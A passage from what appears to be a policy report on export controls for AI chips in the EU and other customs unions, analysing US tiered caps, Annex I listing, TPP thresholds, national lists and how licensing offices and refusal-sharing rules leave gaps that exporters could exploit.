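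A member could try to fill this gap with a new law that punished companies for breaking US conditions on transfers within the EU. Germany might defend such a law by arguing that a serious quarrel with Washington would harm its security. The European Court of Justice accepted in the Libyan furnace case that a serious disturbance to foreign relations may harm a member's security. But that case was about exports to a third country, and the Court said that members should not be able to restrict trade with each other more tightly than trade with outsiders. A German law against sales to Poland would do that if the same chips could go freely to Japan. It would also go beyond the three conditions in Article 11. A court would probably strike it down.

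That leaves enforcement to BIS and to sellers, who can sue a customer for breaking the contract, but either would first have to find out that the chips had moved.

### Europe's objection and the American case

The Commission objected on 13 January 2025, the day the United States announced the restrictions, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission concerned about restrictions announced by Joe Biden* (2025). Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology, and Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, argued in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that selling to the whole EU without limits was in America's own interest. They wrote that the EU and the United States cooperate closely on security and that the EU is "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They hoped to settle the matter with the incoming Trump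 administration.

The statement did not mention the single market, but members of the European Parliament raised it a few weeks later in a question to the Commission. They argued that the tiers divided the single market and put the EU's common approach to AI at risk, according to the European Parliament's briefing for the debate, *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) warned of tension between member states and expected the rule to discourage leading companies from building data centres in the capped countries.

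The United States wanted to ensure that China "doesn’t get access through third countries", according to the headline of Fortune's *Biden administration announces more AI chip export restrictions* (2025). Earlier controls had named particular companies and uses, and Hmaidi and Chang explain that Chinese buyers got round them by hiding the real user, or by buying through unlisted companies and other countries. A country with a fixed allowance has less reason to resell any of it. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS also wanted to reward places that accepted security measures by giving them access to the best chips. On this view, the United States should treat two members of the union differently if one guards its chips better than the other.

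EU members do differ in how they control exports, but the tiers matched those differences only loosely. The Official Journal's note makes a rough comparison possible:

| National measure in May 2026 | Ten members from the top tier | 17 members below it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to license transfers to other members | 5, and Belgium in part | 8 |
| Extra controls on unlisted goods, for public security or human rights | 9 | 10 |

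Top-tier members were more likely to have extra controls on unlisted goods, which gives the American sorting some support. But ten lower-tier members had such controls too, and the power to license internal transfers was about equally common in both groups. These figures count laws in place more than a year after the tiers were set, and don't measure how well anyone enforces them. Hmaidi told Davies that the choice of countries was "baffling", and suggested that the members left out of the top tier may have been less advanced in AI. Davies also quoted Matthew Eitel of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who called Poland "the security anchor of Eastern Europe".

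Even a perfect ranking would have had a weakness inside a customs union, because the scarcity argument holds only if a smuggler has to buy from the capped country's own allowance. A smuggler in the EU could buy chips in Germany, where there was no cap, and ship them out through whichever member had the weakest export checks. Capping that member would have reduced the supply to its honest buyers without closing the route. The American case is sound for a country with its own customs border, but in the EU it applies to the outer border, which all the members share.

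### Brazil and its neighbours

Brazil, the largest member of Mercosur, is the only Latin American country on the United States' list of five, as Lucas notes in *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA* (2026). According to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), the rule includes no reason for listing Brazil, and the most likely one is a project at the port of Pecém in the north-east, where TikTok has planned a data centre.

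Imported goods move much less freely between Mercosur members than between EU members. Mercosur's common external tariff has many national exceptions, including for computer equipment, and free movement applies mainly to goods made within the bloc. When a server from Taiwan enters through Montevideo and goes on to São Paulo, Brazilian customs generally treats it as a new import and may charge duty again. The members agreed in 2004 to phase out this double charging, but progress has been slow.

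This incomplete customs union has an advantage for export control. A lorry from Uruguay has to stop at the Brazilian border, where the importer files a declaration. Brazilian customs officers have no duty to ask for a US licence, so the check does not stop the chips, but it leaves a record. Brazil also publishes import statistics by product and country of origin. If it imported far more servers than US licences and the reports on American buyers could account for, BIS would have reason to ask questions. The EU has no equivalent record at the border between Germany and Poland.

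Large diversions are also easier to detect when the neighbours are small. An extra 50,000 H100s could go unnoticed amid German demand, but in Uruguay they would need a site of about 76 megawatts, and a seller could easily check whether the country had one. Smuggling in small lots is harder to catch, because a single accelerator card fits in a rucksack and electronics have long crossed illegally into Brazil from Ciudad del Este in Paraguay.

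Remote use is the easier way to avoid the controls. A Brazilian company that cannot get a licence can rent computing power from a data centre in Uruguay, and neither the chips nor the service would need a licence if the operator and its customers had no ties to China or another embargoed country. The investment would then go to Uruguay. For a Chinese customer, the need for a licence depends on the computing task. The new rule's remote-access provision covers data centres everywhere, but the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what a social media user sees next. A data centre that ran only such software would still need a licence for its chips if it were in Brazil, but might not need one in Uruguay if its owner were from outside the embargoed countries.

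If that happened on a large scale, the Secretary of Commerce could add Uruguay to the list. This gives the smaller members a reason to watch what passes through them, though none has promised Brazil or the United States that it will.

### Comparing the remedies

The best arrangement for the EU is a single tier for all members, with licences tied to the end user where the supplier state wants more control. This leaves no limits between members to evade and needs no new EU law. The alternatives make sense mainly if the supplier state insists on a fixed number of chips.

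| Remedy | Leakage between members | Main cost | Position in EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tier for the whole union | None, because there is no internal limit | The supplier state cannot single out a weak member | No change needed |
| Pooled cap with an allocation rule | None against the pool, though members may exceed their shares | Members have to share any shortage | Needs an EU decision if the EU does the sharing |
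| Licences tied to the end user | Resale to unapproved users | Vetting and audits, which are hard on small buyers | Few problems if resale clauses are narrow |
| Internal transfer controls | Depends on companies declaring their transfers | Paperwork for every legitimate move | Not available for chips that stay in the EU, unless the law changes |

A licence tied to the end user applies to the company that runs the chips, wherever in the union it keeps them. An approved operator with 100,000 accelerators could move them between Frankfurt and Warsaw, and would need permission only to pass them to someone else. This matches the security concern better, since smuggling depends more on a change of owner or user than on a particular location. But it cannot limit the total number of chips in a country. Universal status under the January 2025 rule was meant to do both, through a 7 per cent limit for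 each country. That limit restored the internal border, because the operator would have had to count its chips in Germany and Poland separately.

Pooling would have helped the EU even if the ten top-tier members had stayed outside. The 17 capped members' allowances totaled 13.4 billion TPP, enough for about 848,000 H100s, and Polish buyers could have used whatever Malta left of its allowance. Chips could still have come in from Germany, which would have been outside the pool, so pooling would have reduced the leakage without ending it.

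The members would have needed a rule for sharing, and each rule favours someone:

- Dividing by population would have given Poland, which has over a quarter of the 17 members' people, around 230,000 H100s, and Malta fewer than 4,000.
- First come, first served is simple, but large companies with their finance ready would win.
- Dividing by past purchases protects existing data centres and keeps newcomers out.
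- Dividing in proportion to requests encourages people to ask for too much. In the two-member model, if Southland asked for 200,000 chips when it needed 100,000, it would get half the pool, or 125,000.

The EU's general procedure for trade quotas, Regulation 717/2008, provides for the last three of these methods. A sensible version for chips would divide most of the pool according to requests, accept only requests with a purchase order, and keep a small reserve for universities and first-time buyers. Unused shares should return to the pool after a few months, or some members will hold allowances that nobody needs.

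The United States has already used a pooled cap for China and Macau. Under a rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, a company can get a licence for certain chips only if its total shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than half its shipments to customers in the United States. If it ships 400,000 to American customers, it can ship up to 200,000 to China and Macau combined. The two are separate customs territories, but chips moving between them do not affect the limit. A pool for the EU could work the same way. It would grow with American sales, so regulators would not have to set a fixed number that new chips soon make too small.

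Internal transfer controls are the least attractive remedy if companies must get permission for every transfer. The EU could introduce them directly by adding accelerators to Annex IV, but it would have to show that this served its members' security and not only America's. A lighter version could follow Germany's general authorisation for moving some Annex IV items within the EU, which spares companies from applying each time. Under a similar authorisation for accelerators, companies could be required only to register and report large transfers.

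Article 11 also lets members ask for extra details, without requiring a licence for the transfer, when encryption products move to another member. Bulgaria and Luxembourg do this. The Parliament and the Council would have to amend the article to extend this rule to accelerators. A company in Frankfurt would then have to tell BAFA about any large shipment to Warsaw.

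## Agreeing one list of controlled chips

EU members can do little to stop chips moving between them, so national controls take effect mainly at the union's outer border. A chip on no European list can normally leave the EU without approval from any European official.

Until November 2025 the EU's common list, Annex I to the Dual-Use Regulation, had no entry written for AI accelerators. By then the United States had controlled them for three years and Finland for 14 months. The EU has since widened the entry it added in 2025, but the original text did not match the American or Finnish rules, so some chips were covered by one set of rules and not another.

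### How a chip gets onto the common list

Most of Annex I comes from export control regimes, informal groups of governments that agree on lists of sensitive goods and then write them into their own laws. The regime for chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members include the United States, Russia and every EU country except Cyprus, but not China. The EU itself is not a member. It belongs to only one regime, the Australia Group on chemical and biological weapons, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

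Every Wassenaar member has to agree before the list changes, so one government can block a proposal. Russia has done so, and Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* presents the EU's new controls as a way round it. A chip now reaches Annex I in five steps:

1. Governments agree that the item needs control. Normally they do this in Wassenaar, which updates its lists once a year. If a member blocks the item there, EU governments can commit themselves to controlling it anyway.
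2. The Commission drafts a new list and consults experts from every member. The Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026) records that the Council's working party on dual-use goods had the 2026 draft on its agenda for 27 January and 21 April, with a revised version arriving a few days before the second meeting.
3. The Commission adopts the list as a delegated act. This is a law that the Commission makes by itself, within limits set by Parliament and the Council, to keep technical details up to date.
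4. Parliament and the Council have two months to object. Either can reject the act, but neither can rewrite an entry.
5. The Official Journal publishes the act, which takes effect the next day in every member. No national parliament has to pass anything.

The last three steps took 68 days in 2025 and 67 in 2026. Preparing the list takes longer. The 2026 update came into force almost ten months after the working party's first meeting on it. The Commission has an urgent procedure for removing destinations from the EU's general export authorisations, which are standing permissions for certain goods and destinations, but it cannot use this procedure to add a chip to Annex I. It used the procedure to remove Russia in May 2022, and the Official Journal published the act a day later.

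Parliament and the Council scrutinise updates to the list but have not blocked one so far. The European Commission counts seven delegated acts under the regulation up to December 2025, six of them updates to the list, and all seven became law. The expert meetings probably affect the list more than this scrutiny does, because governments that dislike an entry can get it changed there.

The Commission's power to update the list lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it expires. The first period ended in September 2026. The Commission was supposed to report on its use of the power nine months before then, but the report is dated 24 July 2026, after the deadline for objections. The Commission adopted the 2026 update on 14 September, a few days into the second period.

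### The 500 series

On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) cites these commitments as a reason for extending Annex I. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) explains that the commitments covered items that EU members supported controlling but that the export control regimes could not agree on unanimously. The new controls were in force less than six months after the member states notified the Commission.

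These entries have numbers in the 500s. In 3A501, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. The next digit normally shows which regime an entry came from: 0 means Wassenaar, 1 the Missile Technology Control Regime and 2 the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A 5 means no regime has adopted the entry. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* (2025), the EU had never before put emerging technologies on its list without agreement in the regimes.

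An exporter can also infer from a 500 number that rivals outside the EU may be able to sell the item without a licence, because other Wassenaar members have not promised to control it.

The legal basis for the 500 series is open to challenge. Article 17(1) of the Dual-Use Regulation, which the European Commission (2025) quoted when it explained the update, allows changes to the list "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" that members have accepted as members of the regimes. A company prosecuted for exporting a 500-series item could argue that a promise among EU governments is not a regime commitment, because Wassenaar did not agree to the controls and Cyprus is not even a member. To meet this objection, the 2025 regulation records that the governments accepted the commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". That argument is strained, but a court might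 accept it, because Article 17 refers to what members have accepted rather than what a regime has decided, and the Council has let two updates of this kind through.

The new route still depends on unanimity, though in a smaller group. If Hungary or Malta had refused to join the May 2025 commitment, the Commission would have had a much weaker case for adding the chips.

### The entry for AI chips

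The 2025 regulation put accelerators in entry 3A501.a.16, which covers integrated circuits with one or more digital processing units and a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. Exporters calculate TPP with the same formula as in the American rules, adding up the scores of all the processing units on the chip. Entry 4A507 covers computers and circuit boards that contain such chips. Annex I applies to used goods as well as new ones, so a data centre needs an authorisation to sell its old H100s to a buyer outside the EU.

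The entry's worked example contains an error. In it, a chip reaches a TPP of 6,000 at either 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The 8-bit figure is correct, but 300 × 16 is only 4,800, so the 16-bit figure should be 375 trillion. The mistake looks like a leftover from the American rules, where the threshold is 4,800.

This could confuse anyone exporting A100s. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so the example puts it over the threshold, while the formula gives it a TPP of 4,992, which is under the threshold. The formula should prevail because it defines the measure, but exporters would be wise to get the licensing office's answer in writing. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation correcting certain language versions of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026) corrected translation errors in eight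 languages other than English, including some errors introduced by the 2025 list.

The 2026 update, Regulation 2026/2288, has been in force since 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from a trade-software company, reports that the update expanded 3A501's coverage of integrated circuits. The Commission's summary, as reported in September in The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), mentions advanced computing chips and electronic assemblies, including chips with one or more digital processing units, but gives no performance figures. Since the 2025 entry already covered chips with digital processing units, the change could be a lower threshold, an additional test or a wider definition. The threshold of 6,000 comes from the 2025 text, so exporters need to check it against the new 3A501 in the Official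 Journal before they classify a chip.

The update also covers chipmaking equipment. AEB lists equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for cleaning single wafers, and for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips. Bollhalder (2026) reports in *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste* that the EU again added its own controls beyond those of the regimes.

### When one member moves first

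A member that does not want to wait for the common list can add items to its own list. Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation lets it ban exports of items outside Annex I, or require authorisation for them, for reasons of public security or human rights. The member notifies the Commission and the other members, and the Commission publishes the member's list.

Before the regulation took effect in 2021, all EU controls came from the regimes, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *EU Compiling National Export Controls Lists*. Spain adopted the first of the new national lists on 31 May 2023, and the Netherlands followed on 23 June. The Commission published both on 20 October, according to the University of Liège's *First EU autonomous controls on the export of dual-use items* (2023).

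Article 10 lets one member require a licence based on another member's published list. Dutch exporters had to comply with the Dutch list once it took effect, but other members could not rely on it until the Commission published it, four months after its adoption.

Even then, Article 10 applies only case by case outside the country that adopted the list. In that country, every exporter of a listed item needs a licence. Elsewhere, the licensing office has to tell a particular exporter to apply for one, as Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *European Commission publishes compilation of national export control lists* explains. The office also needs grounds to think that the items may go to a use that threatens public security or human rights. If a German distributor sells a chip that only Finland lists, Germany's licensing office can require a licence on those grounds, provided it learns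 of the sale before the chip leaves.

The Commission published its latest compilation in July 2026. Lester (2026), in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, describes the three lists in it:

- Spain's is the broadest. It includes quantum computers, surveillance systems, equipment for making and inspecting semiconductors, and 3D printers for explosives and similar materials.
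- The Dutch list is about the machines that make chips, including lithography, deposition, etching and measuring equipment. It grew out of a separate agreement with the United States.
- Finland's covers high-performance chips, along with related computers and technology.

Finland's list was much longer when it took effect on 15 September 2024. The EU's 2025 update took over most of the items other than AI chips. *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force* (2025), from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, lists these as quantum computers and their components, certain etching machines and electron microscopes, metal 3D printers, high-temperature coating technology, and the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography. AI chips stayed on both lists because the two entries differ. A Finnish exporter uses the EU entry number if that entry applies, and the Finnish number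 only for a chip that the EU entry leaves out.

Finland's entry, 3A901.c, also starts at a TPP of 6,000. Aalto University's *National control list*, an unofficial English translation, shows three differences from the EU text of 2025:

- The Finnish entry applies only to chips that can exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting ordinary memory. The EU entry has no such test.
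- The Finnish entry includes analogue chips, which calculate with continuously varying signals instead of binary digits. The EU entry covers only digital processing units.
- In Finland, the bit length is that of the longest number going into or coming out of a calculation. In the EU, only the numbers being multiplied count.

On 5 November 2026 the Finnish government sent parliament a bill to amend its export control act. *Export Control News* (2026), from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, describes the bill as a way to remove overlaps with the EU regulation and make export controls more effective, but does not list the entries to be deleted. The chip entry is an obvious candidate, since most of the chips it covers are now in 3A501. But deleting it would end controls on fast analogue chips unless the EU's 2026 text includes them. Parliament could avoid this by keeping a short entry for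 analogue chips only.

### Chips that fall between the thresholds

To tell whether a chip is controlled, an exporter needs its TPP and, for Finland, the speed of its links to other chips. The table uses the main American threshold of 4,800. The United States also controls some less powerful chips that have high computing power for their area. Rubin is Nvidia's 2026 generation. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links, which Nvidia made for China after the first American controls.

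| Chip | TPP | Links between chips (gigabytes per second) | US entry | Finnish entry | EU entry, 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Arguable | No |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Yes | No | Yes |
| H100 SXM | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 3,600 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The H100 and Rubin are far above every threshold, so they would stay on all three lists after any sensible change to the figures. Such a change could affect whether the A100 and the H800 are listed.

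Suppose the cloud company in Frankfurt upgrades its hardware and sells 2,000 used A100s to a firm in São Paulo. It needs a US licence because the chips are going to Brazil, but the EU's 2025 text requires no authorisation for them. The company would still have to check complete servers against an older part of Annex I, which measures computers by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic. If that does not apply either, German customs has no export authorisation to look for. Compliance with the US rule then depends on the company's honesty and care, and if it forgot the licence, it could ship the chips without anyone in Germany noticing.

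If the company sells H100s instead, it needs permission from both governments. The German licensing office sees the buyer's name and the intended use before the chips leave, and customs has a reason to stop the shipment if it has no authorisation.

The EU entry applies to each chip separately, so the consignment's total computing power makes no difference. The entry would cover a single H100 but none of the 2,000 A100s, even though their combined TPP is about 10 million, the same as that of 630 H100s.

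If the chips were in Helsinki, the seller would have to work out which bit length to use. The A100 multiplies 16-bit numbers but can keep the running total in 32 bits. The EU formula uses the 16 bits, but a literal reading of the Finnish text would use the 32-bit result, giving the A100 a TPP of 312 × 32, or 9,984, well over 6,000. Its links also just meet the Finnish speed test. The seller would need a ruling from the foreign ministry, whereas a seller in Frankfurt with the same chips could rely on the EU formula.

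The H800 shows the weakness of a test based on link speed. It does the same AI arithmetic as the H100, but its links run at 400 gigabytes per second, and its ordinary connection to the rest of the server does not bring the total up to 600, so Finland's entry did not cover it. Nvidia designed the H800 to fall just outside a similar test in the first American controls, in 2022. The United States dropped that test a year later. Finland's list still included the test when it came into force after that, and the EU left it out in 2025.

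The simplest way to close the gap for the A100 would be to lower the EU threshold to 4,800, but this would also cover more ordinary products. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, so shops that sold one to a customer in Turkey would have to consider export licences. Even without this change, the chip in the RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025, meets the EU's 2025 threshold, with a TPP of about 6,700. The EU could instead match the American figure only for chips sold for data centres. That would cover the A100 without bringing in more gaming cards, though smugglers can put gaming cards in servers.

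### One common list or several national ones

In January 2024 the Commission published a White Paper setting out policy options for export controls. According to the law firm Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), the White Paper pointed to the limits of relying on consensus in the regimes and called for Annex I to include items that most regime members supported controlling but a few had blocked. It suggested a delegated act under Article 17(1) as a possible way to do this, and the Commission used one in 2025.

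Free movement is the best argument for a common list. From September 2024 until the EU entry took effect, a company in Helsinki needed a Finnish licence to export H100s to a third country, but Estonia had not listed them. A buyer who wanted to avoid Finnish licensing could have the chips sent to Tallinn and exported from there. Estonia could have used Article 10 once the Finnish list was published, but only if its officials knew about the deal. Exporters can get around national lists inside a customs union for much the same reason they can get around national caps. National lists also put honest companies in the stricter country at a disadvantage, which is why the Finnish ministry, despite having its own list, welcomed uniform controls as a way to keep competition fair.

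A common list also protects members from outside pressure. Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry organisation, says the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking machines to China under American pressure, and argues that with a shared control no member would face such pressure alone. The same article reports observers' warning that the EU should be careful with China, which restricts exports of critical minerals. Members that share responsibility for a control also share the retaliation, so a member with no chip industry could suffer from a measure that mainly serves someone else's security aims.

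The main argument for national lists is speed. Spain and the Netherlands had their own controls more than two years before the first 500-series entries. National lists also give the EU something to copy. Finland's quantum and semiconductor entries went into Annex I in 2025. 3D printers for explosive materials were on Spain's list in July 2026 and were added to the common list that November. By then, officials applying these controls elsewhere could learn from offices that had some experience with them.

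Governments have another reason to keep the option of setting their own controls. The EU treaties leave national security to member states, and a government may have intelligence about a buyer or a technology that it does not want to share with the other 26. If every decision moved to Brussels, that government would have to reveal the evidence or wait.

How well a national list works depends on where the goods come from. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, so a Dutch control covers them when they are first sold. Accelerators arrive from Asia and can enter through any member state, so a control in one country covers only the chips that leave from there. For accelerators, the common list is clearly better, and a national entry is useful mainly as a stopgap.

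The EU could shorten the wait without giving up national lists. Members could agree on the technical wording before the first of them adopts a control. Finland's and the EU's bit lengths, for example, would then match from the start. The White Paper proposed closer coordination of this kind. A fixed deadline would also help. If other members supported a national entry, the Commission could be given six months to propose it for Annex I, and the original member could then delete its own version. In its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*, the Commission has asked for views on how the regulation is working. A revision could state plainly that Article 17 covers items that a regime has failed to agree on.

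The other customs unions could not create a common chip list simply by turning Wassenaar commitments into law, because most of their members have made none. Argentina is the only Mercosur member in Wassenaar, Russia is the only one from the Eurasian Economic Union, and no Gulf state belongs. Their easiest starting point would be to copy the entry in Annex I, as several countries outside the EU have done with other parts of the list. They would then need to update their copy every November, or it would soon differ from the EU's.

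## Getting national licensing offices to decide alike

The H100 is on the EU's common list, so a company in any member state needs an authorisation to sell one to a buyer in Abu Dhabi. Recital 17 of the Dual-Use Regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), leaves that decision to national authorities, and no EU body can grant the authorisation. The national offices work from the same list but have different staff, intelligence and foreign policies. A group with companies in several member states can choose where to apply and can try another office if one refuses.

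There are more licensing offices than member states. Belgium licenses by region, and ESU's *EU Dual-Use Legislation Inventory*, a collection of national laws kept at the University of Liège, has separate entries for Flanders and Wallonia. The United Kingdom's authority also applies the regulation to exports from Northern Ireland.

### One application, step by step

A distributor in Munich wants to sell 125 servers, each with eight H100s, to a data centre operator in Abu Dhabi. The order comes to 1,000 chips and about 15.8 million TPP. It also needs a US licence, but approval from BIS does not replace the European one. The European application goes through these steps:

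1. The distributor finds the right office. Under Article 2(3), the exporter is normally the company that holds the contract with the foreign buyer and decides to send the goods out of the EU. Under Article 12(2), it applies in the member where it is established, so this application goes to BAFA. If the exporter is based outside the EU, the office where the goods are located decides.
2. The distributor tells BAFA who will use the servers, where and for what (Article 12(4)). It usually has to attach an end-use statement.
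3. BAFA consults any other member where the servers are stored (Article 14(1)). If they are in a warehouse in Rotterdam, the Dutch office has 10 working days to object, and in exceptional cases it can ask for up to 30 more. A Dutch objection binds BAFA, but silence counts as consent.
4. BAFA checks whether another member has refused essentially the same deal, and consults that member if so (Article 16(5)).
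5. BAFA weighs the application under Article 15(1). It must consider international commitments, sanctions, national foreign and security policy, the intended use, and the risk of diversion.
6. BAFA decides. A licence is normally valid for up to two years (Article 12(3)) and throughout the EU (Article 12(1)). If BAFA refuses, it must notify the other members and the Commission (Article 16(1)).

The fifth step leaves the most room for disagreement, because Article 15 does not rank these considerations or set a level of risk that requires refusal. The article therefore allows one office to refuse the order because a Chinese investor owns part of the operator, and another to approve it on condition that the operator reports each year where the servers are.

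The European Parliament and Council also set no deadline for the decision. Article 12(5) leaves that to national law or practice, so only the consultations have common time limits. If the consultations in steps 3 and 4 ran one after the other and each took the maximum time, they would last 80 working days, or 16 weeks, and the office could then take as long to decide as its own rules allowed.

It is hard to find out how long licences take in practice. The European Commission's report on 2024 licences gives no processing times, and Article 26 does not require them. QuIC, a quantum industry group, wants faster licensing, but its paper has no data on how long licences take, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *Quantum Export Controls*. Any averages that national offices publish may not be comparable, since one office may count from the day an application arrives and another from the day the file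 is complete. A company choosing between Munich and Milan therefore has to rely on its own experience or its lawyers'.

### The kinds of licence

The Munich distributor applied for an individual licence. The regulation provides for three other main kinds of licence, some of which involve much less checking of each sale.

| Kind | Who can use it, and for what | Number in 2024 | Value in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
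| Individual | One exporter, for one end user or consignee | 18,549 | €24 billion |
| Global | One exporter, for a type of item and one or more users or countries | About 2,100 at most | €36.5 billion |
| National general | Any exporter in the member that issued it, on set conditions | 23,406 | About €1 billion |
| Union general | Any exporter in the EU, on set conditions | 89,388 | €9 billion |

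These figures come from the European Commission, except the number of global licences, which is the total minus the other kinds. The figures for general licences count notifications and uses that members chose to report, so they are incomplete.

The average individual licence was worth about €1.3 million. At $30,000 each, the chips in the Abu Dhabi order would be worth roughly twenty times that, excluding the rest of the servers.

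A global licence suits a company that sells similar goods repeatedly. The exporter normally needs an internal compliance programme, meaning its own procedures for checking customers and uses. Members design these licences themselves, and the Commission says practices vary. The consultation rules also leave a gap for chips, because Article 14(1) requires an office to consult the member where the goods are stored only when the exporter has applied for an individual licence. An Italian company with a global licence covering the Emirates could therefore ship servers there from a German warehouse without Germany having had a binding say.

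An office can issue a large project authorisation for a large data centre built in stages. This is an individual or global licence tied to one project, and it can last up to four years, or longer if the project justifies it.

National general licences could create bigger differences. For example, a member could issue one that let all its exporters send accelerators to South Korea, unless the regulation excluded the item. The member would have to notify the Commission but would not need the other members' approval.

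Union general licence EU001 accounts for 99 per cent of the use of such licences. It covers exports to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. It applies to all Annex I items except those in Section I of Annex II, so it covers accelerators unless that section lists them. Exporters should check the section after each update, because the Commission can remove items from EU001.

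If EU001 applies, the distributor could send 1,000 H100s from Munich to Zurich without an official deciding on the sale. It would cite EU001 in its customs declaration and notify BAFA within 30 days of first using the authorisation, or beforehand if Germany required it. The distributor could not use EU001 to send the chips to a free zone or free warehouse, or if it knew they were for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

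EU001 does not cover the Gulf states, Brazil, India, Singapore, South Korea or Taiwan. Its coverage differs from the American tiers of January 2025, under which H100s going to Zurich would have needed a US licence and could have counted towards Switzerland's cap, even though no European office had to approve the sale. South Korea had no US cap, but a European exporter would have needed permission from its national office to send the chips to Seoul. QuIC has asked the EU to add South Korea to EU001.

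Another Union general licence, EU003, covers the return of goods sent to the EU for repair. The 2021 text lists the Emirates as a destination but no other Gulf state. A repaired server could go back to its original user in Abu Dhabi under EU003 within five years of the first licence, unless it was on the list of excluded items. A server from Riyadh would need a new licence.

### Sharing refusals

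If Germany refuses a chip sale on security grounds and an Italian company then makes the sale, Germany loses the business and the buyer still gets the chips. Exporters call this undercutting, and governments that expect it have less reason to refuse sales.

Article 16 requires licensing offices to share their refusals, with the relevant details, through a secure system run by the Commission. Before deciding on an application, an office must check whether another has refused an "essentially identical transaction", which Article 2(22) defines as one involving items with essentially the same technical characteristics and the same end user or consignee. If it finds one, it must consult the member state that refused. That state has 10 working days to say whether it considers the transactions essentially identical, and the two can agree on up to 30 more. If it does not answer, the rules treat the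 transactions as different.

The definition does not mention quantity, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by splitting an order for 1,000 chips into ten orders for 100. A refusal stays in force until the office revokes it. The office has to review each refusal every three years and, if it keeps the refusal at the third review, explain why.

But the second office can still grant the licence. Its only further duty is to notify the other members and the Commission and explain its decision. This may embarrass a government that often approves what others refuse, but the government can accept that if it wants the sale.

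### Two sister companies and one buyer

Suppose the Munich distributor has a sister company in Milan, and the group is not sure that BAFA will approve the Abu Dhabi order. The group can choose which company signs the contract, and that company will usually apply for the licence in its own country.

If the group first applies through Munich and BAFA refuses, it may sign a new contract for the same servers through Milan. The Italian licensing office will find the refusal and has to consult BAFA. BAFA replies that the deals are essentially identical and that it suspects the operator of reselling chips to China. The Italian office may have other information or be less worried. It can still grant the licence, and the servers can then leave from any port in the EU.

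If both companies apply on the same day, neither office will have a refusal to find, and members don't have to notify each other of new applications. Italy could approve the sale in three weeks, and the servers could be in Abu Dhabi before BAFA refused in the eighth week. Article 23 provides for members to exchange licence data, but requires this only once a year, which is too late to help. BIS might notice first, because either sale would need a US licence for the same buyer.

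The group could also withdraw the Munich application when BAFA starts asking difficult questions. Article 16(1) requires BAFA to notify the other member states once it has decided not to authorise the export. If the group withdraws before then, there may be nothing to notify. In 2024, member states discussed how to interpret Article 16(1) and the definition of an exporter, according to the European Commission.

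A refused deal is harder to catch if it comes back with changes. If the operator sets up a new company in Dubai to buy and run the servers, both the end user and the consignee are different on paper. If it orders H200s instead of H100s, an office has to decide whether the extra memory makes the chips technically different, even though they have the same TPP. Rubin chips would be clearly different, so an earlier refusal for H100s might not lead to a consultation, even though the Rubin chips are far more powerful and the buyer is the same.

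How much influence Germany has over the Italian decision depends largely on where the servers are:

| Situation | Article | What Germany can do |
|---|---|---|
| Milan applies for an individual licence while the servers are in Germany | 14(1) | Object, which binds Italy |
| Germany has refused an essentially identical deal | 16(5) | Explain its refusal, but Italy may still grant the licence |
| The sale might harm Germany's essential security interests | 14(2) | Ask Italy to refuse or revoke the licence, but Italy does not have to agree |
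| The servers are leaving through Hamburg under the Italian licence | 21 | Hold them on certain grounds for 10 working days, or exceptionally 30, but release them if Italy upholds the licence |

The group could avoid the first of these by shipping the servers directly from Taiwan to Milan. If the servers were already in Munich, BAFA could require a transfer licence before they went to Milan, because Germany has taken up that power and the final destination is outside the EU. Germany therefore has much more control over goods on its territory than over goods that never enter it.

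### Chips that are not on the list

National differences are wider for unlisted goods, such as the A100 under the EU's 2025 text. These goods need a licence only under a catch-all control, which applies because of a suspected use or user. Under Article 4, an office can require a licence by telling the exporter that the goods may be for weapons of mass destruction or missiles that deliver them, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for illegally exported military equipment. An exporter that knows of such a use must notify the office, which then decides whether to require a licence.

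Article 4(3) lets members go further and require a licence when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion. The *Information Note* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union in May, lists 16 of the 27 members as having such a rule. They include Italy, Austria, Sweden and Belgium (in Flanders and Wallonia only). Germany, France, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland are among the 11 that do not.

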